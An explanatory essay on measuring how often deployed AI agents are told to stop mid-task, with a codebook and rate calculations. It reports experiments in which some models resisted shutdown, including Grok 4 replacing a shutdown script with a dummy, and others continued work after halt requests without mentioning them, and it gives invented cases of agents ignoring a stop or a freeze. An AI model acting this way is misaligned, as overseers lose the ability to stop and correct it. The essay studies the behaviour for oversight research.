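# Measuring how often deployed AI agents are told to stop before their task is done

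## What the conflict is and why its frequency is unknown

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop to carry out a task. Suppose a company tells one to move 40,000 files from an old server to a new one. The agent copies a batch, checks the copies, deletes the originals and starts on the next batch. About halfway through, an administrator notices that the new server gives the wrong people access to the files, and types "stop". The agent now has conflicting instructions to move all the files and to leave the remaining ones where they are.

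In laboratory tests, some models told to stop before their task is done do stop, while others finish the job and mention the request in their closing summary. Nobody publishes a running count of how often agents in ordinary use receive such a request.

Each copy, check or deletion in the example is a tool call, which is one action the agent takes through software. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next, and a session is a connected series of turns. These terms are not used consistently elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, begins by acknowledging that the field has no agreed definition of an agent. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, which is close to the definition used here.

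A halt signal is any message or action meant to end or suspend an agent's work, whoever or whatever sends it. It can be a typed word, a stop button, an alarm from a monitoring program or a spending limit. A halt occasion occurs when a halt signal arrives before the task is finished, though some cases, such as a request to pause, require judgment.

On some halt occasions, the agent has no choice. If the administrator had ended the agent's process instead of typing to it, that would have been a hard stop, which software outside the model enforces. The typed "stop" is a soft stop, which works only if the agent obeys it. A task-versus-halt conflict exists when the agent receives the signal and can still either stop or carry on. If it then chooses to do new work on the task, that work is a continuation.

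### The Palisade experiments

The best-known evidence that some models carry on comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer on which it could type commands. It had to solve a short series of simple math problems, using a command to fetch each next problem, and submit all its answers at the end. After a few problems, the model received a notice that fetching the next one would shut the machine down. It could fetch the problem and allow the shutdown, leaving the task unfinished, or it could tamper with the shutdown script, for example by changing the file's permissions, and go on working.

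The models differed widely. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instruction about it, and six did so when instructed to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always let the shutdown go ahead unless the prompt explicitly told them to avoid it. Grok 4 interfered in 92.6% of trials. In some of them it replaced the shutdown script with a dummy that did nothing, checked that the replacement had worked, and returned to the mathematics.

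Wording and placement mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. When the user's message told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown, its rate of resisting shutdown fell to 72%. When the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, the standing text a developer uses to configure a model, the rate rose to 97%. One would expect the opposite, since developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority than the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction across models and describe it as surprising.

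Rates of shutdown resistance ranged from zero to 97% in a single environment with a single kind of task. A figure for "how often AI models resist shutdown" therefore means little unless it is reported with the model and the instruction's wording and position.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Critics replied that the models were confused. The prompt included instructions to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent the models from doing so, and most versions did not rank the two instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this explanation in a rebuilt version of the environment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition.

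In 7% of runs without advance warning of a shutdown, Gemini went straight on to the command that would trigger it. The figure was 84% when the first message warned that a shutdown might come and told Gemini to comply. Compliance reached 100% when the team changed the message to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over every other instruction and that the model should keep calling the command. It stayed at 100% when the message added that Gemini would be wiped and replaced by a newer model after the shutdown. The same wording removed the behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. As a control, the team restored the original wording and sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

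Gemini's written reasoning also fits the confusion account. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included some speculation that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

The 7% depends on how non-compliance is defined. Google DeepMind counted any response except an immediate call to the command, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Under Google DeepMind's stricter test, a model failed if it looked around the file system or tried to save its results before complying. Some runs produced no command because the model treated doing nothing as the proper way to accept a shutdown. Those runs should not be counted as an agent continuing its work.

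Palisade responded with more forceful prompts, one of which said that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that this mostly lowered resistance but did not end it. Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”* reported no meaningful resistance from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rate of 23% for o3, and a rise from 93% to 97% for Grok 4. Both articles attribute Grok's rise to the new instructions. ScienceAlert reported 72% when the instruction was in the user's message, so moving it to the system prompt probably explains much of the rise. Palisade accepted that ambiguity might contribute but said it could not explain everything. Its preferred explanation is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded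 for success, taught some models to put finishing above following instructions, though it said this still needs testing.

The two sets of results conflict less than the argument around them suggests. Some prompt wordings suppress shutdown bypassing, while others that look about as clear to a human reader do not. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. A one-week replication on o4-mini, published by the training organisation BlueDot, found a similar difference. With Palisade's code and wording, the model bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it bypassed the shutdown in none of 100 runs.

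Measuring the frequency doesn't require knowing the agent's motive. If the agent in the opening example moves the other 20,000 files, the result is the same whether it was confused or had learned to prefer finishing. Sensitivity to wording is harder to set aside. People who halt a real agent rarely explain first which instruction takes priority, so the cleanest laboratory results may be too optimistic. But the worst results may be too pessimistic, because a user's direct "stop" is less ambiguous than a system notice that a script is about to run, in a setting that looks like a puzzle. I don't know which effect is larger.

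Even the perfect scores don't rule out failures. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 runs with no failures, or about 3% after 100.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a later experiment that is closer to the file migration. Agents carried out a routine health check on a server and were told to halt after the first or second command. They could carry on without sabotaging anything, just by running the next command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials, and ran about two and a half further commands on average. They always acknowledged a halt that arrived as a message in the conversation, but finished the task anyway. They never mentioned one that arrived at the end of a command's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the halt placed in the output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials. These are small samples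 from a single author, the models are old, and the task was read-only, so finishing it did no damage. But the results show that an agent that would never tamper with a shutdown script might still continue after being asked to stop, and that Palisade's measure would miss this.

### Why the rate is conditional

All of these percentages are conditional on a halt arriving. In Palisade's shutdown trials, the experimenters wrote the shutdown notice into the environment. The design therefore fixed how often agents were told to stop, and the results can't show how often that happens in deployment. Other agent tests help little. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Mind* that benchmarks for long tasks largely assume that nobody interrupts the agent. Their own benchmark does interrupt it, by default 60% of the way through, but the messages add to, correct or trim the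 request, and the agent is still supposed to finish.

The number of continuations to expect in a deployment over some period is a product of three factors:

*expected continuations = halt occasions × share that are true conflicts × share in which the agent carries on*

In symbols, E = H × c × p. H is the number of halt occasions, c is the proportion of them in which the agent receives the signal and still has a choice, and p is the probability that the agent continues in such a conflict. Laboratory work estimates p for the models, prompts and tasks that the experimenters chose. It provides no information about H, and it informs estimates of c only by showing what a particular mechanism would do.

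Munirathinam gives an example of such a mechanism, a small program that watched the tool output for the halt text and ended the agent's loop as soon as the text appeared. Across six models, the program stopped 120 of 120 trials. Without it, the models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 trials of the same task. The program turned soft stops into hard stops, which brought c to zero for every halt it caught. It did not make any model more obedient, so p was as bad as before.

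In a real deployment, p is also an average over different kinds of halt. A halt may come near the start of a task or seconds before its end, and it may be curt or include an explanation. If p differs among these kinds, the calculation should multiply the three factors for each kind and add the results. A laboratory value for one kind can stand in for the average only if most halts are of that kind.

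The two fictitious deployments below show the effect of the other two factors. They use the same model, run the same number of sessions and have the same p.

| Invented figures, per month | Coding assistant | Overnight records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Halt occasions (H) | 8,000 | 200 |
| Share that are true conflicts (c) | 75% | 10% |
| True conflicts (H × c) | 6,000 | 20 |
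| Share in which the agent carries on (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Expected continuations (E) | 120 | 0.4 |

Programmers watch the coding assistant and, when it goes wrong, type a message that it reads between tool calls. Hardly anyone watches the records agent, and most of its halts come from a time limit that ends the process outright. The coding assistant produces 300 times as many continuations as the records agent, and someone who saw only the totals might well conclude that it ran on a much less obedient model.

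The operator of the records agent can also infer very little about p from a month with no continuations, because there were only 20 conflicts in which one could have occurred. Even if p were 10%, five times the assumed value, about one month in eight would have none.

### Who could supply the missing factors

Four groups hold parts of the answer: the developers of models, the makers of agent products, the firms that deploy agents, and the users.

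A model developer that sells access through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls its model, sees a very wide range of agents, but only fragments of each. Anthropic can examine a tool call together with its context, such as the system prompt and the conversation so far, but has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. It could see a typed "stop" if one appeared in a request, but a hard stop would mostly look the same as a finished task, because in both cases the requests end. The developer also cannot see what its customers have built around the model, and cannot always tell real work from a test. These limits make H hard for the developer to count, and c even harder.

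The maker of a product can see more. Claude Code, a coding agent, is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow whole sessions, and it has reported that users interrupt the agent in 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. A product maker also knows what its stop button does, including whether the model has anything left to decide once a user presses it. In principle it could work out all three factors, but only for its own product. Claude Code is used overwhelmingly for software engineering, where users may watch their agents more closely than they would elsewhere.

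Deploying firms can see the effects of an agent's actions, which the others cannot. The company in the opening example can check from its own servers whether files went on moving after the administrator typed "stop". It knows who sent the signal and which credentials still worked. It can also stage halts. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then verifies that they have no remaining access and are no longer doing anything. A drill would give the firm a local value for p, based on its real systems and permissions, which is more useful to it than any published percentage. A drill cannot measure H, because the firm decides when to hold it.

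A log can record that a user pressed a stop button during a turn, but it may not show whether they wanted the work abandoned or already had everything they needed and considered the task done. The halt conflicts with an unfinished task only in the first case. Users know which they meant but seldom write it down, and few would notice another tool call or two after the halt unless it broke something.

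## Deciding which stops count

Two people reading the same logs can arrive at very different values for H, the number of halt occasions, and c, the share of them that are true conflicts. A user who presses a key, refuses a permission or types "not like that" has in some sense stopped the agent each time, and the two readers may disagree about which of these to count. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

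1. Did someone or something send a halt signal?
2. Was the task unfinished when the signal arrived?
3. Did the agent receive the signal?
4. Could the agent still act?

The coder stops at the first "no" and records which question got it. An event that gets a "yes" on the first two questions is a halt occasion, and one that gets a "yes" on all four is a task-versus-halt conflict. Counting the halt occasions gives H, and counting the conflicts gives H × c. The coder records separately whether the agent then carried on, because that is used to measure p.

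### How to answer each question

A halt signal counts only if it comes from a person, or from a rule that a person set, and is meant to end or suspend the work. An agent's own pauses don't count. Anthropic's guide for developers lists two cases in which its software asks the user for input: a tool needs approval, or Claude has a question. In both cases the agent is waiting for an answer, and nobody has told it to stop.

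Complaints about finished work don't count either, because the agent has already stopped working. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 recorded coding sessions from open-source developers. They call an interruption during a turn "hard" and a complaint after it "soft", which differs from the distinction between hard and soft stops. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and either interrupted or pushed back on 50.2%, so using the larger figure as a halt rate would overstate it by a factor of about eleven.

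Requests to pause work and requests to end it both count as halt signals. Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which shuts a process down so that someone has to restart it, from an intervention, which interrupts the process for a while and leaves it ready to resume. A driver intervenes, for example, by halting an automatic parking system until a group of small children has gone past. Work done after a pause has properly ended is not a continuation, so the coder should note what was supposed to end the pause. If the user said "wait until I'm back" and the agent resumed after ten minutes on its own judgement, the resumed work is a continuation.

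Whether the task was unfinished depends on what the user wanted, and users often want several things at once. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from recorded coding sessions. Language models listed the outcomes each user sought, with criteria for satisfying them, and the simulator tracked which outcomes the agent had achieved and which no longer applied. A coder can track outcomes the same way by hand, and treat the task as unfinished if any remain. Anthropic found that some users interrupt because they already have enough to continue alone, and these users have in effect given up the remaining outcomes. Where the log doesn't show what the user thought, the coder should mark the case "unclear" and give the total with and without such cases.

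Open-ended assignments need a separate rule. An agent told to watch an inbox never finishes, so every stop it receives would count as a halt occasion, including the one at the end of each working day. Counting only the stops that arrive while the agent is handling an email avoids this, but misses an agent that reads "stop" between emails and answers the next one anyway.

A stop signal counts as received if it reached the model before the model made another decision, whether or not the model acknowledged it. The GPT-4o models in Munirathinam's experiment received the halts in their command output, even though they never mentioned them. If coders required an acknowledgement, an agent that ignored people would show fewer conflicts than one that answered them.

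Whether a stop counts can depend on how the user sends it. In Kimi CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, a message sent with Enter waits until the current turn is over, one sent with Ctrl+S reaches the model right away, during the turn, and Ctrl+C interrupts the agent immediately. Someone who wants the agent to stop might try any of these. After Enter, the agent keeps working because it hasn't received the message, although it may look disobedient to the user. Ctrl+C gives the agent no choice, so only Ctrl+S creates a conflict, because the agent has the message and can choose whether to stop.

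A hard stop can be a halt occasion without being a conflict. Suppose the administrator in the file migration kills the agent's process with 20,000 files still to move. The event belongs in H because the administrator sent a signal while the task was unfinished. But the model made no further decision, so we can't tell whether it would have obeyed. Counting such events as conflicts would make the model look more obedient than the evidence supports, since each would be recorded as a case in which it stopped.

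An agent whose credentials have been revoked can still try the old ones or look for another way in, so if it has also received the halt signal, the event is a conflict.

Actions that the agent dispatched before it received the stop signal don't count as continuation. If it ordered a batch of 500 file copies and read "stop" two seconds later, files might keep arriving on the new server for a minute. That minute counts toward the stop latency, the time from the signal to the agent's last effect on any system. The late copies may do real damage, but they aren't evidence of disobedience, because the agent ordered them before it knew about the halt. To distinguish them from continuation, the coder needs a log that shows the order of events. If the agent could have cancelled the batch and didn't, it has done no new work but hasn't fully stopped either. A separate code such as "left running" records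 these cases without counting them as continuations.

### Coding each kind of halt

Pressing Escape, the interrupt key in Claude Code, stops the current response or tool call mid-turn and keeps the work done so far, so that the user can redirect the agent, according to Anthropic's reference page *Interactive mode*. Because the software stops the agent, an interruption by Escape is normally a halt occasion and not a conflict. If most of the interruptions behind Anthropic's published figures of 5% to 9% were key presses, those figures help estimate H but hardly help estimate H × c. The user's next message needs to be coded separately. For example, "Carry on, but leave the tests alone" is a standing freeze on the tests.

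A typed "stop" that reaches the model between tool calls is the clearest kind of conflict, and a count that excluded it would miss most of what it was meant to measure. The count would be too high if it included messages that were still in a queue, or messages such as "stop using tabs", which a keyword search would match but a human reader would not treat as a request to end the task.

Refusing a permission usually blocks a single action. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a developer's program denies a tool call, Claude sees the accompanying message and may adjust its approach. Nobody has asked it to abandon the task, so the refusal does not count as a stop under the first question. If refusals were counted, they could far outnumber all other recorded stops in a product that asks before every action.

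Some refusals are meant as stops, though, and leaving them out understates the count. In Letta, a toolkit for building agents, a refusal can carry an extra setting that also stops the turn, which makes it a hard stop. Claude Code's plan-approval step, where the agent has finished a plan and is about to carry it out, is harder to classify. Baumann and colleagues found that this step was the last tool call in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. They interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. Someone labeling the data could equally call it a refused permission, and the choice affects about one in seven interrupted turns.

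A standing freeze is given in advance, as in Herrmann's example of an order that someone puts on hold until a court has ruled. It becomes a halt occasion when the agent's task first requires something the freeze forbids. Counting every task carried out during a freeze would inflate H with tasks that never conflicted with it. Ignoring freezes would understate conflicts, probably most of all for unattended agents, because an advance instruction may be the only halt anyone gives them. If the freeze has dropped out of the model's context during a long session, the coder should answer "no" on receipt and record why.

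A time or spending limit counts as a halt signal because somebody set it to end work. If software enforces the limit, it is a hard stop. If the agent is only told that its budget is used up, it can keep spending, so the case counts as a conflict. Overnight agents may reach limits far more often than they hear from people. Including limits can therefore multiply H without changing the number of conflicts, but excluding them leaves out a lot of unfinished work.

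Only some interventions by automatic monitors count as halts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for the go-ahead. Such a block is a permission refused by a machine, and like other refused permissions it fails the first question. After three blocks in a row, or twenty across a session, the product falls back to manual approvals. This suspends the unattended work, so it is a halt occasion. A coder who counted every block could record twenty halts in a session that had one. The fallback isn't a conflict, because the agent has no instruction to stop and needs a person's approval to go on. A monitor that sends the agent a message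 to pause and await review does create a conflict.

A crash is not an instruction to stop, and a rate limit, which makes a program wait when it has sent too many requests, does not normally reflect anyone's wish to end a task. Counting either would make an unreliable service look like an increase in human control. Both can safely be excluded unless the log obscures a real stop. For example, when a user kills the process through the operating system, the log may show only that the agent died.

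The last kind involves several agents at once. An agent can start others, known as subagents, to do parts of its job, and Baumann and colleagues found at least one such delegation in 48% of Claude Code sessions. A stop sent to the parent may not reach its subagents. Claude Code has a separate key combination for killing all background subagents, which the user must press twice within three seconds, and xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* lists a key for killing a selected background task in that company's agent software. The coder should record one halt occasion per signal, because counting each agent separately would turn one stop into nine when eight subagents are running. The coder should then check whether the parent and each subagent received the signal and could act on it, since checking only the parent would miss any subagent that received it and carried on. A subagent that never received the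 signal isn't disobeying it, but a parent that starts another subagent after reading "stop" is.

### Redirection and termination

A user who writes "Stop, do it this way" is ending one piece of work and asking for another. If a perfectly obedient agent that received only a given message would do something next, the user has redirected the task. Otherwise, the user has ended or suspended it.

Every interruption in the web-browsing benchmark by Zou and colleagues is a redirection, because even a message that withdraws a detail leaves the agent with a task to finish. They call these interruptions "informational" because they leave earlier progress valid and supply something the agent needs. In one example, the agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the journey should start from Randyland. A failing run leaves the old starting point in the form and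 reports times for the wrong route, even if it acknowledges the message.

The user never asked the agent to stop, so there was no halt occasion. In a log this still looks a lot like continuation, because the agent received a message and went on as before. A model could do badly on this benchmark and still stop promptly whenever someone told it to.

Other redirections do contain a halt. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a software project, and saw it running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The task hadn't changed, and the user had stopped only the installation commands. In cases like this, the halted work is whatever the user told the agent to drop, and the agent continues past the halt only if it does more of that work.

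A published count should list redirections separately. The most common reason Anthropic found for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing context or corrections, so redirections may well outnumber terminations. Including them without a label would overstate how often people tell agents to abandon a task, but a count without them would miss cases where agents have to drop work they have begun.

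### Three definitions of a conflict

The broadest definition covers every unfinished task that anyone or anything halts. It needs only the first two questions, so a firm can apply it without knowing what the model read. The resulting count measures how often agents' work is cut short, which is useful to people who deal with half-finished jobs, and it sets an upper limit on the number of conflicts. It doesn't show whether the model had any part in the outcome. If the firm replaced typed stops with a button that ended the process, the count could stay the same even though the model no longer had opportunities to disobey.

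The narrow definition also requires that the agent received the instruction and still had a choice about whether to obey, which makes it the task-versus-halt conflict defined earlier. It measures how often an agent could have disobeyed, and it is the only one of the three definitions that gives the right denominator for p. However, the count depends on which controls people use. Users who have learned that an agent ignores typed messages may kill the process immediately, and recorded conflicts then fall even though the agent has not improved. None of the three definitions counts halts that people wanted but never sent. Herrmann argues that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let the process run when restarting is costly.

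A third definition requires evidence in the transcript that the agent weighed finishing against stopping, such as reasoning that mentions both. It fits the ordinary meaning of conflict, a pull in two directions, since an agent that stops as soon as someone asks has shown no sign of one. Researchers who want to know why models carry on also need these transcripts. For instance, part of Google DeepMind's evidence that Gemini was confused came from the model's written reasoning.

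Counting only the stops that an agent mentions would badly bias the count. It would leave out cases where the agent continues after a halt without mentioning it, which is among the worst things an agent can do. The count would also depend on how much of the agent's reasoning the logs keep. SWE-chat has reasoning traces for a little over a third of its sessions, and for the rest a coder would have only the agent's messages and actions.

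The narrow definition is the best choice for a headline figure, provided the broad count appears beside it so readers can work out c. Visible weighing is more useful for labeling conflicts than for deciding which ones to count.

### A codebook and six coded cases

The table assumes that the task was unfinished. The third column describes the error that results from counting an event at a higher code than its default, or from the mistake named there.

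| Kind of halt | Default code | Risk if included | Risk if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt key | Halt occasion; agent cannot act | Inflates conflicts | Understates halt occasions |
| Typed "stop", delivered mid-turn | Conflict | None | Understates halt occasions and conflicts |
| Typed "stop", still in a queue | Halt occasion; not received | Inflates conflicts | Understates halt occasions |
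| Redirection that tells the agent mid-turn to drop some work | Conflict, labelled "redirection" | Inflates the number of abandoned tasks | Understates how often agents must drop work |
| Refused permission | Not counted; no halt signal | Inflates both counts | Understates both if the user meant "stop" |
| Standing freeze that the task runs into | Conflict | Inflates both counts if tasks that never reach the freeze are added | Understates conflicts, especially for unattended agents |
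| Time or spending limit enforced by software | Halt occasion; agent cannot act | Inflates conflicts | Understates halt occasions |
| Monitor blocks one action | Not counted; no halt signal | Inflates both counts | Little |
| Monitor suspends the run | Halt occasion; agent cannot act | Inflates conflicts | Understates halt occasions |
| Crash or rate limit | Not counted; no halt signal | Inflates both counts | Understates halt occasions if a "crash" was a deliberate kill |
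| Stop sent to a parent with subagents | One halt occasion; a conflict if any agent received it and could act | Inflates both counts if each subagent is a separate event | Understates conflicts if the coder checks only the parent |

Two people should test a codebook before anyone relies on it. For their pushback labels, Baumann and colleagues had two annotators refine the rules until they agreed on ten user messages, then label another 90 separately. The annotators had four labels to choose from and agreed on 80 of the 90 messages. The language model that later labeled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels in only 67% of cases, or 79% when it only had to classify messages as pushback or not. Judging whether a user meant to end a task is probably no easier than labeling pushback.

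The following six cases are invented.

1. A programmer presses the interrupt key while an agent is rewriting a test file, then closes the session.
2. An agent is emailing a price change to 300 customers. After 120 emails it reads a message from the manager: "Stop, only trade customers need this." It writes to 15 more private customers before turning to the trade list, and never mentions the message.
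3. An agent is merging duplicate records when it reads "please stop now". Its reasoning notes that two tables remain and that a half-merged database could confuse people, but that the user wants it to stop. It stops.
4. A user types "stop" while an agent is booking meeting rooms. The product holds the message until the turn ends, and the agent reads it after booking the last room.
5. An agent asks to delete an old folder and the user refuses. The agent moves the folder to an archive and finishes tidying up.
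6. An agent's system prompt forbids changes to the payroll system until Monday. On Saturday a user asks it to correct 40 salary records. It corrects them, and neither its reasoning nor its report mentions the freeze.

| Case | Broad | Narrow | Visible weighing | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt key | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Customer emails | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Duplicate records | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
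| 4. Room bookings | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5. Refused deletion | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Payroll freeze | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The number of conflicts falls from five under the broad definition to three under the narrow one, and to one when the coder requires visible weighing. The share in which the agent carried on rises from two in five to two in three, then drops to zero because neither agent that carried on mentioned the instruction. Leaving out the redirected emails would change the narrow share to one in two.

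## Choosing the unit of the rate

The rate is the number of halts the coders settle on, divided by a chosen unit. The table below uses an invented month in which a firm's logs contain 500 halt occasions. A deployment here means one agent set up for one purpose, such as the file migration.

| Unit | Amount in the log | Rate | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 100,000 | 0.5% | How often would software that checks every action meet a halt? |
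| Turn | 10,000 | 5% | How often do people cut short work they have just asked for? |
| Session | 1,000, of which 250 had a halt | 25% | How likely is a job to involve a halt? |
| Agent-hour | 500 | 1 per hour | How many halts should staff expect during a night's work? |
| User | 200, of whom 80 sent a halt | 40% | How common is it for a user to stop an agent? |
| Deployment | 4, of which 3 had a halt | 75% | How many agents need a tested way of stopping? |

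Depending on the unit, a vendor could report a rate of 0.5% and a critic 75% from the same events. The session, user and deployment rates count units with at least one halt, so further halts in the same session don't change them. By contrast, dividing 500 halts by 1,000 sessions gives 0.5 halts per session, which is easy to misread as half of all sessions having a halt. The same choice of unit arises when counting conflicts instead of halt occasions.

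### What different logs call a turn or a session

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses "session" for one execution of a GitHub coding agent, which other studies would call a turn, and "task" for the whole conversation. Logged sessions average 45.6 tool calls, so one stop per session is a rate of 2.2% per call. Tasks average about 78 calls, so one stop per task is 1.3% per call.

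*CacheWise* (2026) counts every request to the model as a turn. In its Claude Code traces, the median ratio of requests that followed a tool's result to requests that followed a user's message was 20 to 1. An interruption rate of 5% of users' turns would therefore fall to about 0.24% if every request counted as a turn.

A message labelled as the user's may come from software, such as a reminder or a scheduled wake-up. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these automated messages from messages written by people, both for Claude Code and for OpenClaw, an agent that people use mainly for communication, scheduling and other personal or office work. The rates below assume exactly one stop in an average session of each agent.

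| Unit | Claude Code, per session | One stop as a rate | OpenClaw, per session | One stop as a rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 1.9% | 22.2 | 4.5% |
| Agent turns (one response from the model) | 23.7 | 4.2% | 13.4 | 7.5% |
| Incoming messages, all sources | 7.8 | 12.8% | 10.7 | 9.3% |
| Incoming messages that the user wrote | 5.8 | 17.2% | 3.3 | 30.3% |

People stop Claude Code more often than OpenClaw per incoming message, but they stop OpenClaw nearly twice as often per human-written message. A per-turn rate should therefore count only the turns that a person started. Turns that software started should be reported separately, because there may be nobody watching them.

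Some logs don't record the unit chosen for the rate. Of the four Microsoft 365 workloads in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), two had a usable turn counter, one had an empty counter, and the coding workload logged tool and session events instead of model calls.

### Converting a per-turn rate into a session rate

If users interrupt 5% of turns, and each interruption is independent of the others, a ten-turn session has a 40% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40). At the 9% that Anthropic reported for experienced users, the chance is 61%.

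Interruptions are unlikely to be independent. A user whose agent has misread the task may stop it four times in ten minutes and then leave it alone for a week. Such clustering lowers the share of sessions that contain an interruption, even when the per-turn rate stays the same. For example, 50 interruptions across 100 ten-turn sessions give a per-turn rate of 5% however they are distributed. If they were independent, about 40% of sessions would contain at least one. If no session has more than one, the share is 50%, and if they fill every turn of five sessions, it is 5%.

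Uneven session lengths also lower the share of sessions that are interrupted. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 9.2 user requests per coding session, but a median of one. If nine sessions have one turn each and a tenth has 91, the average is still ten turns. But with an independent 5% chance of interruption on each turn, only about 14% of those sessions would be interrupted.

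Converting the per-turn rate to an average number of interruptions per session is safer, because multiplying it by the average number of turns doesn't require assuming that interruptions are independent. Baumann and colleagues' dataset has about 12.7 prompts per session, so interruptions in 4.5% of turns come to about 0.57 per session, or about 0.5% of tool calls. Both figures are approximate because the 4.5% covers only Claude Code, while the totals cover every agent in the dataset. Finding the share of sessions with at least one interruption requires counting those sessions.

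Per-turn and per-session rates can also move in opposite directions. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while in its data on new accounts, interruptions per turn rose with experience. The staff and the new account holders are different people, and "interventions" may include more than interruptions. But a single group could show both trends if its sessions got shorter. For example, 5.4 interruptions per session at 5% of turns implies 108 turns per session, while 3.3 at 9% implies about 37.

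### Time at risk

A halt can conflict with a task only while the agent has unfinished work. An hourly rate divides the number of halts by the total length of these periods, which epidemiologists call the time at risk. It gives long runs more weight because they offer more opportunities for a halt, while a per-turn rate counts a long run the same as a ten-second answer. The invented figures below combine 45-second turns, the median length Anthropic reported for Claude Code, with a few eight-hour overnight runs.

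| | Turns | Hours | Halts | Per turn | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short turns | 990 | 12.4 | 50 | 5.1% | 4.0 |
| Overnight runs | 10 | 80 | 2 | 20% | 0.025 |
| All | 1,000 | 92.4 | 52 | 5.2% | 0.56 |

Leaving out the ten overnight runs barely changes the per-turn rate, but it raises the hourly rate about sevenfold because those runs account for most of the hours. An overnight run is four times as likely as a short turn to receive a halt, but the combined per-turn rate of 5.2% doesn't show this difference.

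A rate per hour also needs a definition of which hours count. In Zhu and colleagues' logs of coding sessions, the average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the agent worked for only about 40 minutes and spent the other 92% of the time waiting for the human. One stop in that average session gives a rate of 0.12 per hour open or 1.5 per hour of work. If each wait counts for at most one hour, the session lasts 1.8 hours and the rate is 0.56 per hour. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found far more idle time than working time in one day's traces from three deployed agents, including one that answers questions by searching.

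Working time is the better denominator, since an agent that is waiting for its user has no work in progress to halt. It should include time the agent spends waiting for a tool, because a command can do damage for as long as it runs. But the amount of work an agent does in an hour depends on its speed. Anthropic offers one model in a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If users of that mode halted the agent as often per task as other users do, the hourly rate could be up to 2.5 times as high.

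### Sampling by tool call

A researcher who can't study whole sessions may sample tool calls at random. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of them from its API traffic and warned that such a sample over-represents deployments with many sequential calls. An agent that makes 200 calls in a session adds 20 times as many calls to the pool as one that makes 10.

Suppose the traffic consists of 100 coding sessions with 200 calls each and 1,000 scheduling sessions with ten calls each. People halt 20% of the coding sessions and 2% of the scheduling sessions, which makes 40 halted sessions out of 1,100, or 3.6%. But 14% of all calls come from halted sessions, because the coding agent makes two-thirds of the calls and is halted more often. The 14% measures how much agent activity takes place in sessions with a halt. Reporting it as the share of jobs people halt would give a figure almost four times too high.

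Weighting each sampled call by one divided by the number of calls in its session removes the bias. This requires linking calls into sessions, so it can't be done with Anthropic's API data.

### Four measures from a study of web agents

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people, each working with a browser agent on 20 tasks. They define an intervention event as an unbroken run of steps taken by the human, and compute four measures for each user across all of that user's tasks. The last column shows each measure for an invented ten-step task in which the user takes steps 5, 6 and 10 and the agent takes the rest.

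| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Intervention events ÷ all actions, human and agent | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | Human actions ÷ agent actions | 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average, over human actions, of step number ÷ steps in the task | (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.70 |
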